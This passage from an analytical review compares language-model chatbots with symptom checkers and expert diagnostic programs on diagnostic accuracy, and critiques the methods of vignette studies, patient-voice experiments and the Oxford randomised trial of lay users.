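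The tools also received the cases in different forms. The language models received ordinary text, but DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary. Three doctors therefore marked the important findings in each case, and two members of the DXplain team, who did not know the diagnoses, translated them into those terms. The result shows how DXplain performs when experts prepare its input. People using a symptom checker have to describe their symptoms in the program's terms without that help.

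The team could explain many of DXplain's failures. DXplain favours common diseases when the evidence is weak, but some patients with vague findings such as fever and anaemia turned out to have a rare disease. It also missed a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in a patient who had none of the classic signs, had been ill for two weeks, and had a head scan that showed no bleeding. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, the knowledge base gave too much weight to three weeks of chest pain as evidence against the diagnosis.

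DXplain and the language models often missed different cases. DXplain didn't list the right diagnosis for any version of nine of the 36 cases, but at least one language model listed it in six of those nine. DXplain listed the right diagnosis in seven of the 12 cases that GPT-4 missed. Together the three tools found it in 33 cases, though a doctor using all three would have had to read up to 75 suggestions per patient.

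How a test is set up can matter as much as which tool is tested. Feldman and colleagues cite an earlier test by Rutledge, in which GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis among its first six suggestions in 61% of the same 36 cases. They say this agrees well with their own result of 64%, but their figure allows 25 suggestions. In their test, GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis among its first five suggestions in only 36% of cases. One extra suggestion is unlikely to explain a 25-point difference, so most of it is probably due to the prompt, the information supplied or the marking.

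*Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* (Bridges, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) added 165 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to these 36 and compared GPT-4 with Isabel Pro, another expert system for doctors. GPT-4 included the right diagnosis in its first ten suggestions slightly more often (69% against 65%), but Isabel Pro included it anywhere on its full list in more cases (175 against 164 of 201).

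The team also asked GPT-4 to reorder Isabel Pro's list without adding anything. They report that this raised the number of correct diagnoses to 186, but Isabel Pro had found only 175, and reordering a list can't add diagnoses. Either GPT-4 added some despite the instruction or the counts are not comparable, so this is poor evidence for combining the tools.

When GPT-4 received the same request five times, the share of cases with the right diagnosis among its first ten suggestions stayed between 69% and 72%. But each repeat ranked the right diagnosis differently from the first run in about six out of ten cases, sometimes by more than 40 places.

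The largest comparison is *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025), which gave 5,213 published cases of genetic disease to seven language models and to Exomiser, a program that many genetics laboratories use. Exomiser normally combines a patient's symptoms with genetic data, but here it received only the clinical findings. A computer matched the answers to a database of diseases, because human markers often disagree. In an earlier study of 80 journal cases, two markers gave the same score only 66% of the time.

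Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases. The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, did so in 23.6%. Exomiser ranked the right disease in its top ten in 58.5% of cases, compared with 36.8% for o1-preview. With this many cases, chance can't explain the gap. This result weakens the claim that language models have a natural advantage with rare diseases, at least over a program designed to diagnose them. The best of three language models made for medicine ranked the right disease first in 19% of cases, a lower share than any of the general models.

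However, the test suited Exomiser. Each case was a list of about 16 standard medical terms, the kind of input Exomiser's developers designed it for. Few patients could describe themselves that way. Some of the researchers also belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser. The language models tested are now old, though developers still use Exomiser for comparison. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), for example, compares its own model with Exomiser and other programs.

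### Eye and mouth diseases

Apart from the Rhode Island study, the clearest test of a consumer symptom checker against chatbots is *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Performance in Triage of Ophthalmic Conditions* (Lyons, Arepalli and colleagues, 2023). The team wrote 44 short vignettes covering 24 eye diagnoses. Most diagnoses had one version with textbook symptoms and another in patients' everyday language. In March 2023, the team gave the vignettes to ChatGPT running GPT-4 and to Bing Chat, which connected GPT-4 to Microsoft's search engine, but they entered only one version per diagnosis into WebMD's symptom checker.

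ChatGPT included the right condition in its first three suggestions in 41 of 44 cases (93%), Bing Chat in 34 (77%) and WebMD in 8 of 24 (33%). ChatGPT also did better on the 24 cases given to WebMD. It missed only three of the 44, so it must have been right in at least 21 of those 24. Even if WebMD was right in all three that ChatGPT missed, there would be 16 cases that only ChatGPT got right and 3 that only WebMD did, which would be very unlikely if the tools were equally good. *Innovations in Medicine* cites a separate comparison on eye patients, in which ChatGPT's first ten suggestions always included the right diagnosis and Isabel's included it 70% of the time.

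The eye comparison is the best evidence in these studies that a chatbot can diagnose better than a consumer symptom checker, but it applies only to WebMD and eye conditions. WebMD accepted only symptoms from a fixed list, so the researchers left out anything in the vignettes that wasn't on it. In the Rhode Island study, where WebMD received a list of symptoms from Ada, it did about as well as ChatGPT. The missing details probably explain much of WebMD's poor result on eye cases, although it may also cover eye disease poorly.

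Both chatbots did worse when the cases were written in everyday language. ChatGPT was right in all 20 textbook versions and 17 of the 20 everyday ones, while Bing Chat fell from 18 to 13. Both products used GPT-4, so a good result for a language model may not hold for every product built on it. Bing Chat also suggested putting honey in an infected eye, which could do harm.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Diagnostic Accuracy and Health Information Quality* (Iacob, Qawas and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with search engines on 100 cases from an Australian oral medicine clinic, each with a photograph of the mouth and the patient's complaint. ChatGPT with GPT-4.5 included the right diagnosis in its first three suggestions in 88.5% of cases. DeepSeek v3.1 came second at about 75%, and Google, Bing and Yahoo ranged from 18% to 55%.

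The direction of this result is believable, but the size of the gap isn't very meaningful. The researchers asked every tool, "What are the possible conditions that could cause this?" A chatbot can answer that question about a photograph, whereas a person using a search engine would normally describe the sore or patch. The researchers examined the first 20 websites for each search but don't explain how they got three suggestions from them.

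The 88.5% also can't be a simple share of 100 cases, so it is presumably an average across groups of diseases. The paper dates the tests to between April 2024 and April 2025, but two of the models it names, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out later in 2025, so either the dates or the model names must be wrong.

### A developer's test of its own chatbot

Bhatt, Ayyagari and Mishra (2024), in *A Scalable Approach to Benchmarking the In-Conversation Differential Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested August, a health chatbot made by the Indian company where all three work. August questioned a language model that played the patient in each of the 400 vignettes written by Hammoud and colleagues. The model was told to use simple words, begin with the most distressing symptom and give further details only when asked.

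August's first diagnosis was right in 327 cases (81.8%), after an average of 16 questions. The paper compares this with 67.5% for Avey and 54.2% for Ada. It describes conversations only with August, so the other two scores appear to come from the earlier study by Avey's staff. The vignettes were the same, but different people had entered them into the symptom checkers in a different way, so this isn't a true head-to-head test.

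With 400 cases, chance is a minor concern. The main doubts are about the method. August's developers chose the test, wrote the instructions for the simulated patients and set the marking rules. Doctors marked the answers, and the rules were in some ways stricter than earlier ones, since a broad term such as "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" did not count as correct for chronic bronchitis. But a diagnosis more specific than the reference did count, whereas Fraser and colleagues had rejected a herniated disc for back pain because it was too specific.

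### Findings that recur

| Study | Date of test or version | Cases | Correct diagnosis must be in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | Ada 2018, others 2023 | 30 emergency patients | First three | Ada 63%, ChatGPT 3.5 63%, WebMD 57%, ChatGPT 4.0 50% |
| Lyons and colleagues | March 2023 | 44 eye vignettes (24 for WebMD) | First three | ChatGPT 93%, Bing Chat 77%, WebMD 33% |
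| Feldman and colleagues | January–May 2024 | 36 difficult cases, no laboratory results | First 25 | DXplain 56%, GPT-4 42%, Gemini 1.5 39% |
| Bridges and colleagues | Published 2025 | 201 difficult cases | First ten | GPT-4 69%, Isabel Pro 65% |
| Reese and colleagues | Best model from September 2024 | 5,213 genetic cases | First place | Exomiser 35.5%, o1-preview 23.6% |
| Iacob and colleagues | Given as 2024–2025 | 100 mouth diseases | First three | GPT-4.5 88.5%, search engines 18–55% |
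| Bhatt and colleagues | Published 2024 | 400 vignettes | First place | August 81.8%; apparently from earlier work, Avey 67.5% and Ada 54.2% |

No consumer symptom checker in these studies named the right cause significantly more often than a language model. WebMD did much worse than ChatGPT on eye diseases, while Ada and WebMD did about as well as ChatGPT in the emergency department. Only Exomiser, which patients don't use, clearly outperformed language models.

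The form of the input seems to matter a good deal. Chatbots most clearly outperformed the other tools when the case was presented in ordinary language or as a photograph. The specialised programs did as well or better when the case had already been turned into a list of findings, by Ada in Rhode Island and by doctors for DXplain.

Every team that tested its own product, or one from its own organisation, reported the highest score for that product. The products were DXplain, Exomiser and August, two of which are not language models, so the pattern doesn't favour one kind of tool. It does make studies by outsiders more valuable. Only two of those studies ran a consumer symptom checker, and both used chatbots from 2023.

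## Whether written test cases predict accuracy on real complaints

Most of the scores so far come from vignettes, and researchers disagree about how well they predict accuracy for people typing in their own symptoms at home. Supporters of vignettes can argue that a model that names the right disease in 47 of 48 cases has shown it can diagnose, and should do nearly as well for anyone who describes their symptoms properly. Critics reply that whoever writes a vignette has already done much of the diagnostic work by including only the details that matter.

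Kopka and Feufel, who are among the critics, write that clinicians mostly compose the test cases with access to the diagnosis and test results, and that the cases are idealised and unambiguous. Some of the cases also describe problems that few people would look up, such as recurrent mouth ulcers, which are easy to recognise after the first time.

### A textbook case in a patient's words

One of the 45 vignettes from the 2015 audit of symptom checkers describes a 30-year-old man whose right eye has been painful and swollen for a day. The correct diagnosis is a stye, an infected gland at the edge of the eyelid. A real patient with the same symptoms might type this invented message: "my eye is all puffed up and sore since yesterday, my daughter had pink eye last week so is it that?"

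| Detail in the vignette | In the patient's message | Effect on the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Redness and tenderness at one spot near the edge of the lower lid | "all puffed up and sore" | Points to a stye |
| No crusting | Missing | Counts against conjunctivitis (pink eye) |
| No injury, allergies, or new soaps or creams | Missing | Counts against a scratch or an allergic reaction |
| No change in vision, and a normal eyeball on examination | Missing | Counts against more dangerous causes |
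| Nothing about the family | Daughter had pink eye | Favours conjunctivitis, wrongly in this case |

The man could supply nearly all the missing details if someone asked. He knows whether he can see normally, and he could find the red spot in a mirror, but he doesn't know that these details matter. He also adds a clue that someone writing a vignette would probably have cut. It is sensible to mention, but it points to the wrong disease.

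Language models may be less accurate when a case is told in a patient's words, even if all the facts are there. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam questions in three voices: a clinician's, that of a patient under financial and work pressure, and that of a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. An automated audit checked that each version kept the original facts. Twelve small open models then answered the multiple-choice questions. They were right 63.5% of the time with the clinical version and about 54% with the patients' versions, which means 26% more errors.

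In one case, the clinical version describes a patient with a form of frontotemporal dementia as having "no hallucinations", while in the other version the patient says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models chose the right disease from the clinical version, but when given the patient's version, eight chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for causing visual hallucinations.

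Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Having each model rewrite the story as a clinical vignette and then answer from that rewrite halved the gap. This supports the critics, since test-case writers normally do that rewriting before a model receives the case.

The size of the loss is less certain. The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and usually contained extra medical details, and three physicians rated them less realistic. The largest model had 24 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the models behind the popular chatbots. The loss didn't shrink with size among these 12 models, but their range of sizes is too narrow to show whether it would in larger ones. In the 2023 eye study by Lyons and colleagues, though, ChatGPT with GPT-4 also did worse on the cases in everyday language.

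### Cases from patients' own posts

In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid rewriting. They collected two weeks of posts from June 2023 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. They drew 45 posts at random, in proportions that matched the symptoms people usually enter into symptom checkers. They corrected typing errors and standardised units, but otherwise left the text unchanged. Two physicians agreed on how urgently each person needed care.

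Kopka and colleagues compared results for 45 posts with those for the 45 vignettes from 2015. In October 2023, 198 Americans without professional medical training judged 20 of the posts each. Two students entered all 45 posts into 12 symptom checkers between October 2023 and January 2024. In November 2023, one person gave the posts to five chatbots, which ran on GPT-4, Llama 2, PaLM 2, Pi and Claude 2. The researchers measured only triage advice, so the study bears indirectly on suggested causes.

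| Correct urgency | 2015 vignettes | Patients' posts | Expected on the posts from the case mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 60.9% | 62.4% | 62% |
| Symptom checkers | 48.9% | 67.8% | 52% |
| Language models | 57.8% | 67.6% | 67% |

Symptom checkers were 19 percentage points more accurate on real posts than on written test cases, and language models were 10 points more accurate, while laypeople's overall accuracy hardly changed. Critics of written test cases might have expected the untidy posts to lower the scores.

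The mix of cases can explain most of the language models' gain. The 2015 set has equal numbers of cases at the three levels of urgency, but the published percentages imply that the posts included only two emergencies, along with 30 cases that needed a doctor and 13 that needed only self-care. A program that told everyone to see a doctor soon would score 33% on the 2015 set and 67% on the posts, which is almost exactly what the language models and symptom checkers scored. The last column of the table shows what each group would score on the posts if its success rate at each level of urgency were the same as on the 2015 set.

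The symptom checkers did much better than that calculation predicts, but their test had become easier. The two students often got different advice from the same tool, and the team counted a case as correct if either student got the right answer. In the older test, one research assistant entered the cases. The companies also had three years to update their products.

The groups did change in different directions on self-care cases. Laypeople recognised 46.7% of them in the vignettes but 34.6% in the posts, and language models fell from 18.7% to 6.2%, while symptom checkers rose from 31.7% to 46.8%. The results for emergencies are nearly worthless because there were only two cases.

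The ranking of the symptom checkers also changed between the 2015 vignettes and the posts. On a score that accounts for skipped cases, Drugs.com fell from first to joint seventh and Ada from second to sixth, while Symptomate rose from joint eleventh to joint third. The top eight tools on the posts scored within six points of each other, so chance could explain much of the change. But someone choosing a tool by its score could easily have picked a different one using the posts than using the vignettes.

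Even these posts are more complete than what people usually type. According to a preprint of the study, *Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models* (2024), the team read 526 posts and kept 45. Among the rejected posts, 46 contained too little information and another 86 made no sense without a picture. The sample therefore leaves out the least detailed complaints, which are the most likely to expose a weakness in a tool that doesn't ask questions.

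Posts are also a poor test of tools that do ask questions, because the tester can answer only from the post. According to Kopka and Feufel, when an answer is missing, clinicians supply one from their own expertise, while laypeople guess or ignore the question. Kopka and Feufel recommend choosing "not sure", which is more honest but leaves the symptom checker without the answers it depends on.

Researchers are also trying to build realistic cases from records. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (2026) describes a method that condensed 50,000 triage assessments into 514 cases, each weighted by how many assessments it represents. Experts still have to refine the cases before publication.

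### Questions from a university competition

*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a week-long competition at an American university in autumn 2024. The 34 participants, all students or staff, supplied 212 real or imagined health queries and put them to a chatbot of their choice. One of nine physicians rated each answer. The physicians judged 76.2% of the answers valid, including 84.6% of those from GPT-4o and 73.6% of those from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

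An answer counted as valid if it scored at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 meant "average". There was no reference diagnosis to compare it with, so the share of valid answers is not a diagnostic accuracy rate. Some participants posed as medical professionals. The organisers also offered $1,000 for the entry with the best ratings and another $1,000 for the participant whose entries looked most harmful, so some people had a reason to provoke bad answers. The comparison between models is weak because Gemini supplied 140 of the answers and GPT-4o only 26. The study mainly shows that physicians found many faults in the answers that 2024 chatbots gave to questions written by ordinary people.

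### What failure on 80% of differential diagnoses means

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), the *JAMA Network Open* study that HealthDay reported on, looks much more damaging to language models. The researchers tested 21 models during 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. They used 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and revealed each case in stages. The model had to say which conditions could explain the symptoms, then which tests to order, and later give a final diagnosis and a treatment.

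Rao and colleagues write that failure rates for the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%, and HealthDay reports that the rate was above 80% for all 21 models. Failure rates for the final diagnosis were below 40%. The models had to select every option that applied, and an answer failed if it missed a correct option or included an incorrect one.

Suppose the correct options for the woman with the sudden headache were subarachnoid haemorrhage, a torn artery, meningitis and migraine. A model would fail if it left out only migraine, or if it named all four and added sinusitis. Under top-3 scoring, both answers would be correct as long as the first three diagnoses included the haemorrhage, her actual disease. A model could therefore fail more than 80% of these questions and still have a top-3 accuracy above 90%.

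All-or-nothing marking can produce a very high failure rate even when the answers are fairly good. If a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right only 18% of the time (0.75 to the power of 6) and fails the other 82%. The health website Peter Attia MD puts the models' accuracy on differential diagnosis at about 75% when partial credit is allowed.

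Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* compares a final diagnosis rate of more than 90% with a differential diagnosis failure rate of more than 80%. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 90% figure appears to allow partial credit and the 80% figure doesn't. In a statistical model based on ordinary accuracy, accuracy was still about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis questions than on final diagnosis questions.

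Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early. They may be right, but the failure rate doesn't show this, because a model also fails if it lists too many conditions. The scoring rule also treats missing a haemorrhage the same as adding a harmless extra possibility, though the consequences for a patient are very different.

Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* includes a reaction from Susana Manso García, a general practitioner who works on AI for a Spanish society of family doctors. She praised the study's systematic design and thought the models' weakness in differential diagnosis was the most important finding. But she noted that written cases leave out the interaction between doctor and patient, that the models may have seen these public cases in training, and that medical students did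 the marking. The models also had no access to outside tools, so the results could understate what they can do in practice.

The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, although many chatbots now reason at length before they answer a hard question. And they did not give the cases to doctors, so nobody knows how often a doctor would fail under the same rule. The study is good evidence that these models are worse at listing every possible cause than at giving a final diagnosis, but poor evidence about how often a chatbot would miss a patient's disease.

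### Taking information away from the same cases

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of missing information more directly. It tested Llama 3.3-70B, an open model, on 469 cases from medical exams and journal quizzes, both with all the details and with one kind of information removed at a time. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results and 16.6 without scans and other images, but only 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination.

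Patients at home can report symptoms but usually have no laboratory results or scans, which the model relied on most. Removing symptoms from the cases lowered accuracy only slightly, but this doesn't mean that symptoms matter little, because the cases still contained test results, which often point to the disease without the symptoms.

People at home often start with a single complaint. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, Ma, Chen and colleagues tested the two models on the records of 160 patients who had come to a Beijing hospital with low back pain. Each patient had one of eight conditions, with twenty patients per condition. Six of the conditions were musculoskeletal, such as a slipped disc, a fracture from osteoporosis or a tumour that had spread to the spine. The other two were multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) and urinary disease.

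On 5 December 2025, the researchers gave both models the main complaint alone and, in a separate conversation, a structured 33-item questionnaire. The questionnaire covered details of the pain, other symptoms, past illnesses and some physical examination findings.

| | Main complaint only | With the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.1: correct diagnosis, 120 musculoskeletal cases | 35.0% | 87.5% |
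| DeepSeek V3.2: correct diagnosis, 120 musculoskeletal cases | 48.3% | 76.7% |
| ChatGPT 5.1: potentially dangerous errors, 80 high-risk cases | 48 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2: potentially dangerous errors, 80 high-risk cases | 38 | 28 |

DeepSeek was more accurate than ChatGPT when given only the complaint, but less accurate with the questionnaire. A ranking based on full descriptions could therefore mislead someone who types only one sentence. The questionnaire made the largest difference for fractures from osteoporosis, where ChatGPT's correct diagnoses rose from 2 out of 20 to all 20. Both models also matched more of the three alternative diagnoses the surgeons listed, with the average rising from about 1.3 to 2.0.

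The questionnaire helped more with some diseases than with others. In the myeloma cases, ChatGPT correctly classified the problem as non-musculoskeletal and chose the right department in 11 of 20 cases from the complaint and 12 of 20 from the questionnaire. DeepSeek did so in 9 and 11 cases respectively. Doctors usually need laboratory tests to find myeloma, so better questions about symptoms could not have solved this problem. For tumours that had spread to the spine, both models gave the right diagnosis more often with the questionnaire, but they also classified the problem as non-musculoskeletal more often. The extra symptoms may have made these cases look more like blood cancer.

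The fall to 35% probably overstates how much accuracy an ordinary user would lose. The prompt told the models to name a cause only if they judged the problem to be musculoskeletal. Going by the published figures, ChatGPT got this step wrong in 22 of the 120 musculoskeletal cases, so it had no chance to name the cause in those. The mix of patients also made guessing harder. When the models had little information, they tended to name common conditions, which is sensible in an ordinary clinic but works badly in a sample where spinal tumours are as common as slipped discs.

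The researchers also took the complaint from a line in a medical record, which they translated into English, rather than from the patient's own message. A real user might well write more than one sentence. The 87.5% score depends partly on examination findings that a person at home doesn't have. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show how much a chatbot would gain just by asking the patient more questions.

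In the Beijing study, two experienced orthopaedic surgeons first listed alternative diagnoses separately, and their lists agreed only moderately. If specialists differ this much about which alternatives belong on a list, many doctors would probably also fail the all-or-nothing marking that Rao and colleagues used.

### Which tools lose most when information is thin

Language models lose a lot of accuracy when they have little information, but these studies don't show whether they lose more than symptom checkers do, because none of them gave a symptom checker the same cases with and without some of the details. Someone using a reference page may also settle on the wrong disease if they overlook an important symptom.

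The study of Reddit posts comes closest to a fair comparison, because symptom checkers and language models received the same real complaints. They scored almost the same. But the study measured judgments of urgency rather than diagnosis, it excluded the least detailed posts, and the students couldn't answer questions about anything the patient had left out. The study of emergency patients in Rhode Island is also inconclusive, because Ada had already collected the details that WebMD and ChatGPT received.

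In principle, a symptom checker should lose less accuracy when the first message is short, since it uses the main complaint only to decide what to ask next. A chatbot that asks good questions could also limit the loss. Testing this requires patients who can answer both tools' questions, since a written case contains only the answers its author included. Simulated patients are not a reliable substitute, because neither they nor exam questions predicted how well people did with chatbots in the Oxford trial. Researchers have begun to collect real conversations about symptoms through Fitbit with people who can at least answer follow-up questions.

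## What people conclude after using each tool

Most of the tests described so far end when the tool has produced its list of causes, but a person at home still has to read the list and decide what is probably wrong. A correct suggestion doesn't help much if they overlook it or don't believe it. Many people make this decision before they see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

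Two randomised trials have measured what people conclude. A team at Oxford compared chatbots with web search and other ordinary sources, and scored the conditions that people named. A team in Berlin compared Ada, a symptom checker, with ChatGPT, but scored only how urgently people thought the patient needed care. Neither trial shows what people think the cause is after using a symptom checker.

### The Oxford trial

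In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report on 1,298 British adults who imagined that they had fallen ill. Between 21 August and 14 October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a health site they trusted, most often the NHS website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers stopped when each group had supplied 600 answers.

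Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold and hay fever to pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage. In the haemorrhage scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The text also describes his degree course, habits and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered. Because the scenarios were new, the models could not have seen them in training.

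Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named all the conditions they considered relevant. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' combined list. For the headache, that list included meningitis and cluster headache as well as the haemorrhage, so the test was more lenient than top-1 accuracy.

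The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly, but people who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than all three chatbot groups. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which works out to naming one in about 45% of their answers. They were also 1.57 times as likely to name a condition that the doctors had marked as dangerous.

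The four groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged urgency. Overall, people chose the right level of care about 43% of the time and tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

The article's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group", which is correct for urgency but understates the result for conditions. On the Oxford group's web page, Bean and colleagues overstate the findings when they write that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment. The trial had no group that relied on judgment alone, so it can't support the advice about judgment.

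Results from such a group would be useful. Participants were assigned at random, so the chatbot users presumably knew about as much medicine beforehand as the control group. Either searching taught people more than the chatbots did, or the chatbots led some people away from an answer they would otherwise have given. The second is possible, because about half of the American participants in the largest before-and-after study of web search could name the right cause before they looked anything up. But that study used different cases, and the Oxford participants gave no answer before using their tool.

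### How the right condition gets lost

A user's final answer could lack a relevant condition because the chatbot never mentioned it, or because the user didn't include it even though the chatbot had mentioned it.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
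| Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval for the average) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

With GPT-4o, the success rate fell by 29 percentage points between the test of the model alone and the conversations, and by at least another 31 points between the conversations and the users' answers. The second drop may be larger than 31 points, because some users probably named a relevant condition that the chatbot had not mentioned.

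Command R+ did worst of the three models when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant condition in the most conversations. Its users then named the fewest relevant conditions. The three models rank in a different order on each of these measures.

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. In the gallstones scenario, one user left out where the pain was and how often it came, both of which point to gallstones. The chatbot suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

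The same article attributes about half of the mistakes to users, but the researchers counted incomplete first messages in a sample of 30 drawn from all conversations, whether or not the conversation ended in a mistake. With a sample this small, the true share of incomplete first messages could be between about 36% and 70%.

Missing information may also not explain all of the first loss. When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked for all relevant conditions and counted an answer as correct if any one of them matched. In conversation, the chatbots mentioned only 2.21 conditions on average, which gave them fewer chances of a match than a longer list would have.

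The second loss occurred when users chose among the conditions that the chatbots mentioned. A typical user saw two or three, and only 34.0% of all the conditions mentioned were on the doctors' lists. Users' final answers contained 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were right. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users' own judgment improved the selection by less than five percentage points.

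Readers have the same difficulty with a reference page that lists nine causes of a headache without ranking them. A chatbot could rank the causes for the person asking, but the users in these conversations evidently did not learn which suggestion to take seriously.

The chatbots also made mistakes of their own. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, the model's response focused on a single unimportant term in the user's message ("pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other). One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to the same British user.

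Some users made it harder to get a good answer by asking closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite a reply only about stress. Two seemed to judge the chatbot's advice as they would a person's, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld a symptom to test whether the chatbot's suggestions were right. But some users coped well, including one who steered Llama 3 back to the right answer after it misinterpreted the symptoms in the kidney stone scenario.

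People who used GPT-4o or Llama 3 were about as confident in their answers as the control group, even though they were right less often. GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions. Users' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot has helped them find the cause of their symptoms.

Users with medical knowledge can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students who used a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students in the control group. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model made the correct diagnosis and none of the others did. Medical students know which findings to report and can recognise a good suggestion, as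 they can when searching the web.

The students' cases may also have left more room for improvement because some of the diseases were rare. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions, which many people already know or can find with a search engine, and they acknowledge results might differ for rare ones. Their trial is therefore weak evidence against the claim that a chatbot helps people think of a disease they have never heard of.

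### Two descriptions of the same haemorrhage

In the trial's best-known example, two people read the haemorrhage scenario and described it to GPT-4o. One reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room, with painkillers if needed. The other wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", also mentioned the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this person to go to an emergency room or call the emergency services, and named meningitis and a brain haemorrhage as possible causes.

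Only the second person said that the headache had started suddenly. That was the most important fact in the story, and in the earlier worked example it sharply raised the probability of a haemorrhage. A doctor who read the two messages would also have been more alarmed by the second. Bean and colleagues nevertheless call the messages very similar, and Andrew Bean told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences".

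The first reply was still bad. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis even if it comes on slowly, so the first person also needed urgent care. A doctor would have asked how the headache began before suggesting a dark room. The answer was in the participant's scenario, so they would probably have given it.

The example can't show how much of the difference came from the wording. GPT-4o might have given the first person better advice on a second try, since its replies vary. The second person also asked directly what to do, which may have prompted a reply about urgency. Adam Mahdi, who led the research, said nobody knows why the replies differed so much, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

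### Why exam questions and simulated patients did not predict the result

Developers often test a medical chatbot on exam questions before they release it. To see whether such a test would have revealed the problem, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions, in the style of medical licensing exams, about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for doctors. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer. Overall, a model's exam score on a topic barely predicted how well its users would do.

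That is understandable, because neither of the two losses can occur in an exam question. The question, like a vignette, comes with the relevant symptoms already selected, and nobody has to decide whether to believe the model's answer.

The low correlation may be partly due to the small number of questions on some conditions. Only six were about tinnitus and ten about the haemorrhage, so a single question could move a score by 10 to 17 percentage points. But this noise can't explain why people scored so far below the models in nearly every comparison.

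Replacing real people with simulated patients, which do hold a conversation, gave different results. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario, and told it to use simple language and pretend it had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well in different scenarios.

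The simulated patients were also much too alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten made the right choice about urgency or all ten made the wrong one, but people given the same scenario usually disagreed. A language model with the whole scenario in its input tends to report the symptoms accurately and follow the advice it receives, whereas a person may forget to say where the pain is or ignore a correct suggestion because it sounds unlikely.

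The trial used only ten scenarios per model, so it can't rule out a moderate relationship between simulated and real results. Even so, scores from simulated patients, such as the 81.8% for the chatbot August, should be treated with caution. That score also measured August's own diagnosis, not the conclusion a person would have drawn from it.

### Objections to the Oxford trial

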